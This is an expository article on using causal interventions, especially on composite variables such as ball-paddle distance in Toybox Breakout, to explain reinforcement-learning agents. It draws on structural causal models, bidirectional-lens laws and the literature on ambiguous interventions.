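# Causal interventions on composite variables for explaining reinforcement-learning agents

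## Agents, state attributes and causal interventions

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, repeatedly acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Some well-known agents play video games, and many play well for reasons that nobody can readily state. An experimenter can look for those reasons by pausing the game, changing something, and seeing whether the agent behaves differently when play resumes. Such a change is a causal intervention. Experimenters often want to change a composite variable, a quantity computed from several numbers in the game's memory, such as the distance between ball and paddle. Setting a composite variable is harder than overwriting one stored number, because many combinations of those numbers can give the same value and because the game's rules may undo the change a moment later.

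### Breakout as a decision problem

The Atari game Breakout is a convenient example because its rules are short. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play, the ball knocks bricks out of a wall at the top, and the player loses a life when the paddle misses the ball. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, which documents a version for researchers, the player has five lives and four actions: launch the ball, move left, move right and do nothing. The agent receives the screen as a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide.

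A state is a full description of the game at one moment, including information that a single frame lacks, such as which way the ball is travelling. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual reward for Atari games as +1 if the score rises, 0 if it stays the same and −1 if it falls. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The game's transition function gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, after the agent acts.

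Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, combine these pieces in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a), a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected sum of discounted rewards large.

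When the whole arrangement is software, its randomness comes mostly from number generators that start from a seed. If the experimenter fixes the seeds, the transition function and the policy both become ordinary functions: the same state and action lead to the same next state every time. A stretch of play then becomes something one can run twice, with a single difference between the runs. (Machine-learning software sometimes has sources of randomness that no seed controls, so this works less cleanly for some trained agents than for others.)

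If a problem is small enough, one can simply read the agent's policy. Early reinforcement-learning programs stored the policy as a table with a row for each state, so anyone could look up what the agent would do in a given state. Breakout has far too many states for such a table. Its wall has 108 bricks, each either present or gone, which gives 2¹⁰⁸ patterns, about 3 × 10³², even without counting the ball's positions. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the image and outputs a choice of action. The network stores what it has learned in numeric weights. Anyone can inspect these weights, but none of them carries a label such as "aim for the gap", and any one decision depends on a great many of them together.

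The score is a poor substitute. In Pong, another Atari game, one agent can reach a perfect score by playing roughly as a person would, while another can do so by exploiting a flaw that lets it win without moving. People who watch agents play tend to explain the behavior by attributing intentions to them. Foley and colleagues point out that some of the most prominent of these explanations concern Breakout, including the idea that agents deliberately dig a tunnel through the wall to send the ball behind it. They object that such claims were practically untestable because the game was as opaque as the agent.

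### Toybox and its atomic attributes

That opacity comes from how researchers usually run the games. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for research, runs the original programs on an emulated console. It outputs either the screen image or the console's memory, which consists of 1,024 unlabeled bits. The ball's position must be somewhere in those bits, and a patient person could find it by reverse engineering, as the collection's designers did for the score. But the environment provides no labeled variable for reading or changing the ball's position.

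Toybox is a set of three Atari games, Breakout, Amidar (a maze game) and Space Invaders, rewritten from scratch to remove this obstacle. *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), a longer paper on the same software, explains that each game keeps its data in two records. Config holds what normally stays the same once a game has begun, and State holds whatever may change from one frame to the next. At any point the experimenter can pause the game, export State as JSON (a plain-text format of nested named fields), edit it and resume play from the edited version. The code is open, and the project's repository, toybox-rs, offers a Python interface for interventions, but its maintainers have confirmed that it works only for Python 3.6 and 3.7, which are now rather old.

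Atomic attributes are the values at the lowest level of the export's nested fields. In Breakout each is a whole number, a decimal number or a true/false value. Examples include `balls[0].position.x`, which is the ball's horizontal position, `paddle.position.x`, `ball_radius`, `lives` and `bricks[57].alive`. There are more than 1,500, and nearly all of them describe bricks. Each of the 108 bricks has nine attributes, but position and size each split into an x and a y, and colour splits into four values, so each brick has fourteen atomic attributes and the wall has 1,512. An atomic attribute is the finest detail the software can log. In Toybox the experimenter can usually set it too, which may not be true in other programs.

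Tosch and colleagues could not copy the Atari games exactly in Toybox because they had neither the source code nor a full specification, so they compared how well agents learn in each version. They trained ten agents with each of three standard algorithms, for 50 million steps per agent, and found similar scores and roughly the same ranking of agents in both versions. This supports treating the two versions as comparably difficult, but not as interchangeable. Agents trained on only one version of Breakout failed to score on the other, even though the two look almost identical to a person. Experiments in Toybox are therefore best read as evidence about agents trained in Toybox.

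### Structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Being able to edit a number is only useful if it is clear what the edit means, and for this the literature borrows from the theory of causal inference. A simple agent helps to make the definitions concrete. StayAlive is a scripted agent, which is to say that a person wrote its policy by hand. With ball.x and paddle.x as short names for the two horizontal positions, measured from the left, its whole policy at each time step is:

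- move left, if ball.x < paddle.x
- move right, if ball.x > paddle.x
- make no move, otherwise

A structural causal model, as Deng and colleagues define it, has four parts: endogenous variables, which are the variables of interest; exogenous variables, which represent outside influences or noise; a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its own noise; and a probability distribution over the noise. For StayAlive, the endogenous variables include ball.x, paddle.x and the action at time t, and the two positions at time t + 1. The three-line rule above is the function for the action, and the game's physics supplies the functions for the positions. The noise comes from the start of the game, when Breakout picks one of four combinations of ball position and direction. Drawn as a graph, the model has arrows from ball.x and paddle.x to the action,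 and from the action to the paddle's next position.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In Toybox, do(ball.x = 140) at time t means setting ball.x to 140 in the exported state, regardless of the position the physics had produced, and then resuming the simulation from that state.

This differs from observing that X has the value x. Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference with sailors and scurvy. The conditional probability P(healthy | ate fruit) describes the sailors who happened to eat fruit, who may differ from the rest in other ways that also affect their health. P(healthy | do(fruit)) describes the whole crew under an order to eat fruit, so it is the probability a captain needs to predict the order's effect.

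A counterfactual is a question about a case that has already happened, such as whether this particular sailor, who ate meat and fell sick, would have stayed well on fruit. To answer it within a model, one keeps the noise at its values from the actual case, changes the variable in question, and recomputes the outcome. Deng and colleagues note that collecting data on counterfactuals is generally impossible in reality, since nobody can put the sailor back on the same voyage. A game with fixed seeds is an exception, because the experimenter can restore the saved state, keep the seeds, change one attribute and run the alternative. If the seeds don't control all of the agent's randomness, the best available substitute is to run both versions many times and compare how often the outcome occurs.

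### Why logs of play are not enough

Interventions are needed because statistics on recorded play cannot always show what an agent responds to, even though millions of frames are easy to record. Any agent that plays Breakout competently keeps its paddle near the ball, so ball.x and paddle.x rise and fall together in its logs. Each then predicts the agent's behaviour about as well as the other, whichever of them the agent in fact follows.

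Suppose a second agent ignores the ball. It recognises which of the four starts it has been given and replays a memorised list of moves that kept the paddle under the ball during training. Foley and colleagues include a memorised sequence of actions among the possible explanations for their trained agents' behaviour. If the second agent's moves happened to match StayAlive's, the two logs would be identical, including the strong correlation between where the ball is and where the paddle goes. Yet StayAlive tracks the ball, while the second agent would continue its routine even if the ball were somewhere else.

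More recording does not help much, because one kind of situation rarely occurs. Once StayAlive has lined up its paddle, the ball is almost never far off to one side, so hardly any frames show what the agent does when the ball is there. Statisticians call this a failure of positivity, meaning that some combination of values needed for the comparison has little or no chance of appearing in the data. Tosch and colleagues observe that a researcher who can neither intervene in the environment nor look inside it has only observational data to reason from.

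With an editable state the question takes a few seconds. Take a frame in which ball.x is 100 and paddle.x is 104, so that StayAlive moves left, and change one attribute at a time:

| Change | ball.x | paddle.x | StayAlive's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 104 | left |
| do(ball.x = 140) | 140 | 104 | right |
| do(paddle.x = 60) | 100 | 60 | right |
| do(ball.x = 20) | 20 | 104 | left |
| do(bricks[57].color.r = 0) | 100 | 104 | left |

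The memorising agent would go left in every row. The second and third rows show that both positions matter to StayAlive. In the fourth row, the experimenter changed an attribute that StayAlive uses, but the action stayed the same because the ball was still on the left. A change in behaviour is good evidence that an attribute has an influence, while one attempt without a change is only weak evidence that it has none. The brick's colour is irrelevant to StayAlive, but the last row alone could not prove it.

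An agent as simple as StayAlive is useful for testing explanations because its policy is known. It uses exactly two of more than 1,500 attributes, and brick colour is not one of them. If a method for explaining agents attributes one of StayAlive's moves to a brick's colour, the method is wrong. Explanations of a trained network can't be checked against a known policy in this way.

### Concepts with no attribute of their own

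Two coordinates are enough to explain why StayAlive moved left at a given moment. They are less useful for answering questions that a person watching the game would probably ask, such as why it reached a particular ball in time. StayAlive's rule keeps the paddle under the ball, so to make it miss, the experimenter would have to place the ball both far to one side and low, leaving the paddle too little time to get across. "The ball was too far away and too close to the bottom" is a sensible explanation, but it describes a relation between the ball and the paddle, and Toybox's record of the state has no entry for that relation.

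The same goes for most of what people say about games. They talk about distances, the top row of bricks, how many bricks remain or whether an enemy is closing in, while the software stores coordinates, colour values and true/false flags. The colour of Breakout's top row is spread over the red, green and blue values of eighteen bricks, 54 attributes in all. The number of remaining bricks isn't stored, so changing it means choosing which bricks to delete. Whether an enemy is a threat in Amidar depends on where the player and the enemies are, and presumably also on how the enemies move, and two reasonable people might well compute it differently.

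Such a quantity is usually easy to compute from a state, but setting it is harder. The horizontal distance between ball and paddle is |ball.x − paddle.x|, which is 4 in the frame above. The software cannot carry out do(distance = 40) directly, because distance is not something it can set. The experimenter could leave the ball at 100 and move the paddle to 60 or 140, or leave the paddle at 104 and move the ball to 64 or 144. The distance is 40 in all four cases, but StayAlive moves left in two and right in the other two.

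## How composite variables are defined and set, and which dependencies they preserve

Toybox has no rule for choosing among those four ways of making the distance 40, so whoever defines the variable has to supply one. Emma Tosch, one of Toybox's designers, worked out a formal scheme for this in 2020 while building AutoExp, a program that looks for explanations of an agent's behaviour by trying one change to the game after another. In her scheme, a composite variable is a list of atomic attributes, called its constituents, plus the code that reads and writes them. The scheme allows any list, but in practice people choose lists that match something they would say about the game, such as the colour of the top row or the third column of the wall.

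### Getters, setters and samplers

The code consists of three functions. The getter takes a state and returns the composite's value in that state. The setter takes a value and a state, and changes the constituents so that the composite has that value. The sampler picks the value to set. For an atomic attribute, the getter just looks up the number, the setter overwrites it, and the sampler draws a new one from the values in recorded play. AutoExp smooths the recorded values into a continuous probability distribution and draws from that, which is convenient but can produce unrealistic values.

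Tosch separates the sampler from the setter so that a researcher can change how often each value is drawn without changing the code that sets it in the game. Some composites require replacing the default sampler. Suppose the composite is the whole wall, coded as one number with a binary digit for each brick. The default sampler would treat 7 and 8 as neighbours, but in binary they end in 0111 and 1000, so those two walls differ in four bricks, whereas 8 and 0 differ in only one. Smoothing over such numbers therefore makes no sense, and Tosch advises drawing each digit independently.

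Composites can also contain other composites. For example, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between ball and paddle has a horizontal part x and a vertical part y, each a composite variable with its own getter. The getter for the straight-line distance calls both getters and returns √(x² + y²). Setters are harder to nest than getters, because setting the distance also requires choosing how much of it is horizontal and how much is vertical.

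### Valid interventions

Tosch's definitions refer to the game's concept space, written C here, which is the set of all its meaningful states, including some that no play could reach. A wall with every second brick missing might never come up in a real game, but a person who saw it would still know what a good player should do, so it belongs to C. In the most general sense, a valid intervention is a function f such that

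f : C → C is total, and f(s) ≠ s for every s in C.

"Total" means f gives a result for every state in C. So an intervention must work on any meaningful state, produce a meaningful state, and always change something.

For a single attribute the definition is more concrete. Write s[a] = v if attribute a has the value v in state s, and write s[a/v′] for the state one gets by overwriting that value with v′. Then

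s[a/v′] is a valid atomic intervention if and only if v′ ≠ v and s[a/v′] ∈ C.

An intervention must change the variable's value, so in a frame where ball.x is 100, overwriting it with 140 is valid but overwriting it with 100 is not. This is stricter than the usual do-operator. In a structural causal model, do(ball.x = 100) is valid even if the ball is already at 100, because it replaces the function that determines ball.x, and the replacement would show up in other runs. Tosch's two definitions are also slightly inconsistent. The instruction "set ball.x to 140" changes nothing in a state where the ball is already at 140, so it fails the general definition, which covers all states at once, but satisfies the atomic one in nearly every state. Validity is best judged in the state where the experimenter intervenes, where requiring a change is reasonable because a search program that writes back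 the old value wastes a run.

### Order-independent and order-dependent composites

For composite variables Tosch distinguishes two types, according to whether the order of writing matters. Let A = [a₁, …, aₙ] be the constituents and V the list of values that they should end up with. Then s[A/V] is a valid composite intervention of type 1 if there are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that

s[A/V] = s[a₁/f₁(A), …, aₙ/fₙ(A)],

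each s[aᵢ/fᵢ(A)] is a valid atomic intervention, and for every pair of different constituents

s[aᵢ/fᵢ(A)][aⱼ/fⱼ(A)] = s[aⱼ/fⱼ(A)][aᵢ/fᵢ(A)].

Each f is a rule that sets one constituent's new value, possibly using the current values of any of the constituents. Two brackets in a row mean that the setter applies one rule and then the other, with the later rule using the values as updated by the earlier one. The composite is order-independent if applying the rules in any order, or all at once, always produces the same state.

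The formula does not quite match those words. Tosch's condition covers pairs of different rules, fᵢ ≠ fⱼ, where she presumably meant pairs of different attributes. As written, two attributes that share the rule "take the sum of both" would count as order-independent, although starting from (1, 2), one order gives (3, 5) and the other gives (4, 3). Checking pairs only from the starting state is also too weak once there are three constituent attributes. Each pair must give the same result in either order from every state along the way. For example, suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 0 and their rules set them to 1, while a₃ is 5 and its rule is a₁ × a₂. From the starting state, the order doesn't matter for any pair, but when all three are set, a₃ ends up as 1 if it is set last and 0 if it is set first.

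An intervention of type 2 has the same ingredients, except that the setter applies the rules one after another,

s[A/V] = s[a₁/f₁(A)] ⋯ [aₙ/fₙ(A)],

and at least two orderings of the constituents lead to different states. Some values depend on others that the setter must already have computed, so it cannot do everything at once.

Tosch's main example of type 1 is the colour of the top row. Its constituents are the 54 colour values of the row's eighteen bricks. The setter takes a colour as three numbers and writes the red number into every red attribute, the green number into every green one and the blue number into every blue one. It can write these values in any order. A data dependence graph has an arrow from one value to another when a program computes the second from the first. In the graph for this setter, arrows run from the colour to its three components and from each component to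 the bricks, but no arrow runs from one brick to another.

(Read strictly, the definition also requires every constituent to change. If the old and new colours happened to share a red value, eighteen of the 54 writes would change nothing and the intervention would not be valid. Leaving those attributes off the list for that one intervention solves this.)

The horizontal distance between ball and paddle is her example of type 2. When its setter has to produce a distance v, it goes through these steps:

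1. Pick one of the two objects at random.
2. Draw a new horizontal position u for that object from its own sampler.
3. Choose between u + v and u − v at random, and take the result as the other object's position.
4. Write both positions into the state.

To set the distance to 40, the setter might pick the paddle, draw 90 for it and place the ball at 130. This moves both objects without using their old positions. The setter's data dependence graph has an arrow from paddle.x to ball.x if the paddle is picked first and from ball.x to paddle.x otherwise, so the direction varies from call to call. The random choice between plus and minus affects the second object's position but not the graph. The setter also calls a sampler itself, so choosing values and writing them are less cleanly separated than the design suggests.

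The effect of order is easier to see in an example without the random draws, where the ball starts at 100, the paddle starts at 60, and the target distance is 20. The rules are ball.x := paddle.x + 20 and paddle.x := ball.x − 20.

| How the setter applies the rules | ball.x | paddle.x | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| not at all (starting state) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| ball first, then paddle | 80 | 60 | 20 |
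| paddle first, then ball | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| both at once, from the starting values | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If the ball's rule is applied first, the ball moves to 80, and the paddle's rule then gives 80 − 20 = 60, where the paddle already is. If the paddle's rule is applied first, the paddle moves to 80 and the ball stays where it is. Both orders produce the right distance but leave the objects in different places. Applying both rules at once gives the wrong distance, because both objects move, each to a position that would be right only if the other stayed still.

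The statements ball.x = paddle.x + 20 and paddle.x = ball.x − 20 are assignments, not equations. As equations, they would be equivalent, and infinitely many pairs of positions would satisfy them. A structural causal model that contained both would be circular, with each position a cause of the other, and it would not determine where either object is. Choosing an order removes the circularity by keeping one object in place.

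### Whether the type belongs to the variable or to its setter

Tosch presents these as two types of variable, but the type depends at least partly on how the setter is written, and one change to the state can qualify as both.

Starting again with the ball at 100 and the paddle at 60, an experimenter can move the ball to 90 and the paddle to 70 with either of two setters. The first uses constants, ball.x := 90 and paddle.x := 70. The order doesn't matter, so this setter is type 1. The second uses ball.x := 90 and paddle.x := ball.x − 20. The result is (90, 70) if the ball is set first but (90, 80) if the paddle is set first, so this setter is type 2. Tosch's definitions require only that suitable rules exist, and for the change from (100, 60) to (90, 70), they exist under both definitions.

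Final values that are computed beforehand can always be written into the state as constants, in any order. Tosch's own setter for horizontal distance works this way. It calculates both positions, stores them in temporary variables, and then writes them to the state, so swapping its last two lines would make no difference. Order matters only in the arithmetic, because the program needs one position before it can compute the other.

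That is presumably why she turns to the data dependence graph, which records the arithmetic. But even in that graph, the arrow from one position to the other depends partly on how the setter is written. The setter could produce exactly the same behavior by drawing a temporary number u and then computing paddle.x := u and ball.x := u + 20. Both positions would then depend on u, and neither would depend on the other.

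The difference between a row's colour and a distance is more than a matter of coding style. A realisation of a composite's value is any setting of its constituents that produces that value. The realisations of a distance of 20 include (80, 60) and (100, 80), but not (80, 80), which combines the ball's position from the first with the paddle's position from the second. This is the failure in the last row of the table. No pair of separate lists, one of permitted ball positions and one of permitted paddle positions, can include all these realisations and still guarantee a distance of 20 when positions are chosen freely from each. Separate lists do work for the top row's colour, but only trivially, because a given colour fixes all 54 values and each list has one entry. In mathematical terms, the realisations of a colour form a product set and those of a distance do not.

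This property belongs to the variable because it depends only on the getter. If the realisations don't form a product set, a setter that leaves the choice of realisation open must coordinate the constituents. It can process them in order, base them on a shared random draw, or use a realisation picked in advance. Setting the number of remaining bricks also requires this coordination. To go from a full wall to 107 bricks, the setter must delete exactly one, and handling each brick separately could delete two or none.

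### Reading back the value

Surprisingly, neither type's definition includes the getter. V is a list of values for the constituents, so the formulas don't guarantee that setting the distance to 20 produces a distance of 20. An obvious test is to set a value and then read it back.

Database researchers have a well-developed theory of this, because they often let users edit a simplified view of some data and then have to update the full data to match. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, use the word "lens" for a pair of functions that do this. The function get extracts a view a from the full data c, and the function put takes a new view together with the old data and returns updated data. A well-behaved lens satisfies two laws:

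get(put(a, c)) = a  (PutGet)

put(get(c), c) = c  (GetPut)

For a composite variable, c is the state of the game, a is the composite's value, and get and put are its getter and setter. PutGet is the round-trip test, which requires that reading a value after setting it returns the same value. GetPut requires that writing back the current value leaves the state unchanged. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, a pair of functions satisfies PutGet but fails GetPut. The data consist of a piece of text and a number, the view is the text alone, and every put resets the number to 0. The text always reads back correctly, but a put can also change the number, which isn't part of the view.

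Tosch's setter for horizontal distance has the same defect. It passes the round-trip test for any distance that fits on the board, since the two positions always differ by v, but it fails GetPut. With the ball at 100 and the paddle at 60, the distance is 40, and setting it to 40 again might put the ball at 30 and the paddle at 70. StayAlive would have moved right and now moves left. An experimenter who looked only at the setter's input might attribute the change to the distance, which is still 40. By Tosch's definition this is a valid intervention, because the state has changed although the composite has not. Writing a composite's own value back is therefore an easy control run, since any change in behaviour must come from the setter's side effects.

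*Bidirectionalization For The Common People* (2025) includes another law, PutTwice, under which writing the same value twice has the same effect as writing it once. It follows from PutGet and GetPut. After put(a, c), the getter returns a by PutGet, so putting a in again writes back the current value, which changes nothing by GetPut. The distance setter also breaks PutTwice, because each call makes new random draws. It would satisfy the law if both calls used the same draws.

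A setter without these side effects is easy to write. It leaves the paddle where it is and moves the ball to the required distance on whichever side it is already on, or to the right if the ball is directly above the paddle. This setter satisfies both basic laws, but it violates PutPut, a law that Foster and colleagues treat as optional, under which a second put completely erases the effect of the first. For example, if the ball is at 20 and the paddle is at 60, setting the distance to 10 moves the ball to 50. Setting it to 0 and then to 10 moves the ball to 60 and then to 70, because at distance 0 the setter has no record of which side the ball came from. This would do no harm in AutoExp, which goes back to the original state before each new attempt, but it could mislead someone who makes several changes in a row.

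The laws can rule out a bad setter, but they don't determine which setter is right. Foster and colleagues point out that a get function generally has many put functions that satisfy the laws. For example, a setter that moves only the paddle and one that moves only the ball would both satisfy GetPut and PutGet.

The published setter for Euclidean distance would not run as printed because it uses an undefined name, `ivar_name`. Even with that corrected, it sets the wrong distance unless the ball is directly above the paddle. It samples a value for one of two attributes and places the other exactly v away, in the direction that keeps the paddle below the ball. This sets the vertical distance to v and leaves the horizontal distance unchanged, but the getter combines both. For example, if the ball's horizontal position is 100 and the paddle's is 60, setting the Euclidean distance to 30 produces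 a vertical distance of 30, and the getter returns √(40² + 30²) = 50.

Perhaps the listing is really the setter for vertical distance under the wrong heading. Supplying all four coordinates wouldn't help, because the function unpacks its list into two variables and Python would raise an error. Adjusting only the vertical positions wouldn't be enough either. If the horizontal distance is 40, the straight-line distance is at least 40, so a target of 30 requires horizontal movement too. A correct setter would choose a horizontal part h no larger than v, set the vertical part to √(v² − h²), and pass each part to its own setter. For a distance of 50, the parts could be 30 and 40. The two component setters write to different coordinates, so the main setter could call them in either order, but it must choose h before calculating the vertical part.

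It is hard to tell from a printed listing whether AutoExp's working code had the same fault. The fault would matter because AutoExp's experiments include a variable for the Euclidean distance. With this setter, a change that the program attributed to that distance would really be a vertical change, combined with whatever the random draw did. A test that sets a few hundred random values and reads each one back would have caught the problem.

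### Preserved arrows and preserved independence

Tosch writes that a type 1 composite may change the joint probability distribution of its constituents but preserves the structure of their dependencies, while a type 2 composite may not preserve that structure. How much this should reassure someone who uses only type 1 composites depends on what "dependency" means.

The claim is correct about direct causal links between bricks, because the colour setter never computes one brick's colour from another's and so adds no arrow between them. But the setter can make the colours statistically dependent. Suppose it recolours two bricks, and the red value can be 0 or 200, each with probability ½. If each brick gets its own draw, the combinations (0, 0), (0, 200), (200, 0) and (200, 200) each have probability ¼. If the bricks share one draw, as in the top-row setter, only (0, 0) and (200, 200) can occur,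 each with probability ½. The colours are then perfectly correlated because the draw is their common cause, although neither colour causes the other.

Experimenters have good reason to avoid such common causes. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines study how many experiments it takes to discover which variables cause which. They model each intervention as a variable from outside the system that directly affects a single target, and they assume that simultaneous interventions are independent of each other. A footnote says that their results don't generally hold for "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables in a correlated way. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) also requires two independent intervention variables for two simultaneous targets. By this standard, setting the top-row colour is a fat-hand intervention, since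 a single draw of red affects eighteen attributes.

This limits what the experimenter can conclude. For example, an agent might respond to the colour of just one brick in the top row. Recolouring the whole row would change its behaviour, so the experimenter could naturally but inaccurately conclude that the agent responds to the colour of the top row. More data from the same setter would not correct this mistake, because the eighteen red values always move together. The experimenter would have to recolour some bricks and leave others alone. The correlation is not a problem for someone who only wants to know whether repainting the row has an effect, because it is part of what "the colour of the row" means.

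The type of a composite doesn't determine the strength of the correlation either. Suppose the distance setter draws the paddle's position with a standard deviation of 40 and places the ball 20 to the left or right of it with equal probability. The correlation between the two positions is then 40/√(40² + 20²), or about 0.89. The bricks are perfectly correlated, so the composite that adds an arrow produces the weaker statistical dependence.

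Tosch's claim that a type 1 setter preserves dependencies is accurate only in the narrower sense that the setter doesn't add arrows among its constituents. It can still remove arrows that already exist. Eberhardt and Scheines explain that when several structural interventions act at once, all arrows between their targets disappear, since each target now depends only on its own intervention. A type 1 setter overwrites all its constituents in this way. For example, if a game normally copied the second brick's colour from the first, the setter would override that rule for the frame in question. Breakout has no such rule, so the setter removes no dependency there, but it could easily do so in another game.

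The arrow that a type 2 setter adds also exists only while the setter is running. Suppose the setter has put the ball at 130 and the paddle at 90, and the experimenter then edits the state again to move the ball to 150. The paddle stays at 90, and the distance is now 60. If ball.x had become a cause of paddle.x in the game, the paddle would have moved as well. A data dependence graph of the setter is therefore a poor guide to the causal graph of the game, and Tosch warns that the correspondence between graphs of low-level parameters and causal graphs of higher-level concepts may be unclear.

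### Interventions that leave a variable's causes in place

The interventions described so far overwrite a value regardless of how it came about. Eberhardt and Scheines call these structural interventions and contrast them with parametric ones, which change how the target depends on its usual causes without removing that dependence. In their example, assigning people an income at random would cut the link between income and education, while giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year would leave that link intact. In Breakout, `ball.x := ball.x + 40` is a parametric intervention because the new position still depends on where the physics had put the ball.

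Other authors use the words hard and soft for this contrast, though they don't always draw the boundary in the same place. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines soft interventions broadly enough to include hard ones, which set a variable to a constant. Its example of a soft intervention makes a variable Y true exactly when another variable X is at most 5. The rules in a type 2 setter can usefully be seen as soft interventions in this sense. If the experimenter leaves the paddle alone and applies ball.x := paddle.x + 20, the paddle keeps all its usual causes, but ball.x loses its own and depends only on paddle.x.

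*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) gives "structure-preserving intervention" a still stricter meaning, which is easy to confuse with Tosch's claim about type 1 composites. A function f(PA, N) computes a variable X from its direct causes PA and its noise N. The intervention do(X = x) discards this function, but a structure-preserving intervention keeps it, along with the actual values of the direct causes. It then draws a new noise value n′ from the usual distribution and sets X to f(PA, n′). Over many repetitions, this leaves the joint distribution of the observed variables unchanged.

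Janzing and colleagues explain the purpose of structure-preserving interventions with three trains, where a delay to A delays B, which in turn delays C. Suppose A is 10 minutes late, and B inherits those 10 minutes and adds 5 of its own. An ordinary intervention could make B run on time and measure the effect on C, but this would also remove the delay B inherited from A. To measure how much delay B itself adds, a structure-preserving intervention keeps the inherited 10 minutes and redraws only B's own contribution, so that B might be 12 minutes late instead of 15.

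Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply this idea to agents to explain why a different action would have changed an outcome. In one example, an AI recommends treatment for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override the recommendation. In a case where the treatment failed, a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. Their method attributes 45.6% of this effect to how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

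One method divides up the part of the effect that runs through the patient's condition by measuring how much uncertainty about it disappears when the noise at each step is known. This is interpreted as a form of structure-preserving intervention. In the sepsis case, knowing the patient's counterfactual state at step 13 removes nearly all of the uncertainty. The method uses ordinary do-interventions only on actions, so the simulator's mechanisms stay unchanged. AutoExp instead overwrites the state of the environment and leaves the agent's policy unchanged.

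The method works through noise, so it can assign credit only where there is noise. In a second experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, two agents delivered objects on a grid where random penalties on certain coloured cells were the only source of randomness. The method assigned credit to just four states, all at moments when an agent was crossing coloured cells. They note that in a fully deterministic environment, the method would not divide the effect among states.

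Breakout in Toybox is close to that extreme. The game's own physics are random only in the choice of one of four starts, so a structure-preserving intervention on the ball's position could only swap one start for another. That would not distinguish StayAlive from the memorising agent, which has a list of moves for each start. Distinguishing them requires putting the ball somewhere the game's own rules would not have put it.

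## When several low-level settings give the same composite value

StayAlive's move at a distance of 40 depended on which realisation of that distance the experimenter picked. When that happens, setting the distance to 40 has no single effect, and any single effect that is published partly reflects which realisation the setter used. This is probably the most serious threat to experiments with composite variables, because the results alone don't reveal it.

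### When the choice makes no difference

Tosch's example of the problem is a count of objects, which the experimenter can lower only by choosing particular objects to delete. She hopes these choices form an equivalence class, meaning that they are interchangeable ways of setting the count. If they aren't, she concludes, the count is the wrong variable for the causal model.

Breakout's full wall of 108 bricks has only one arrangement, but there are 108 ways to leave 107 bricks and about 2.5 × 10³¹ ways to leave 54. Which bricks remain doesn't affect StayAlive's next action, because its rule ignores the bricks, but it can affect the score. If the experimenter deletes a whole column of six bricks, the ball can pass through the gap and bounce around behind the wall. Deleting six scattered bricks from the bottom row also leaves 102 bricks but opens no such gap.

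The condition therefore has to name an outcome. If r and r′ are two realisations of the same composite value, they are equivalent for an outcome Y when

P(Y = y | do(r)) = P(Y = y | do(r′)) for every y.

A composite value has a well-defined effect on Y if all the low-level settings that produce it have the same effect on Y. Two settings with the same count may still affect Y differently, because the same count means only that the getter returns the same number for both.

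### Total cholesterol

The standard example comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), in which Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers do not know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with them give different results. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention ambiguous if the chosen value of the variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

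Their invented figures show how much can depend on this:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The probability of heart disease in the whole population is about 0.48. Setting total cholesterol to medium lowers it to 0.1 if HDL is the high component and raises it to 0.8 if LDL is. Low and high totals each come from only one combination of HDL and LDL, so only the medium value is ambiguous. Transplant medicine has the same asymmetry. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that donated livers differ in quality, so "receiving a transplant" covers several treatments, while not receiving one is always the same.

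Spirtes and Scheines consider how to answer someone who asks for the effect of a medium total. One can give the whole range of possible effects, put a prior probability on each underlying combination, or say that the question has no determinate answer. One should not give a single figure, such as 0.1, without warning that others are possible. But a randomised trial produces a single figure with no such warning. If the trial's drug happened to raise HDL, the result would be 0.1, and nothing in the data would show that another drug could have led to 0.8. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, but it can't reveal that the treatment was one of several. An experimenter who always uses the same setter has the same problem.

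In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total: 0.1 if it is low, 0.3 if medium and 0.8 if high. Both ways of reaching a medium total now give a risk of 0.3, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. But the example also includes a "Disease 1", which depends only on HDL, with a probability of 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. The same intervention still has an ambiguous effect on that disease.

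Ambiguity can also mislead programs that infer causes from data. Suppose such a program is given data on total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and a "Disease 2" that depends only on LDL. Diseases 1 and 2 are independent of each other, but each is correlated with total cholesterol. For ordinary variables, this pattern rules out total cholesterol as a cause of either disease, because a cause of Disease 1 that was also correlated with Disease 2 would make the two diseases correlated. So the program predicts that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1, but changing it through HDL would have a large effect. Once Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous interventions, the correct output becomes "can't tell".

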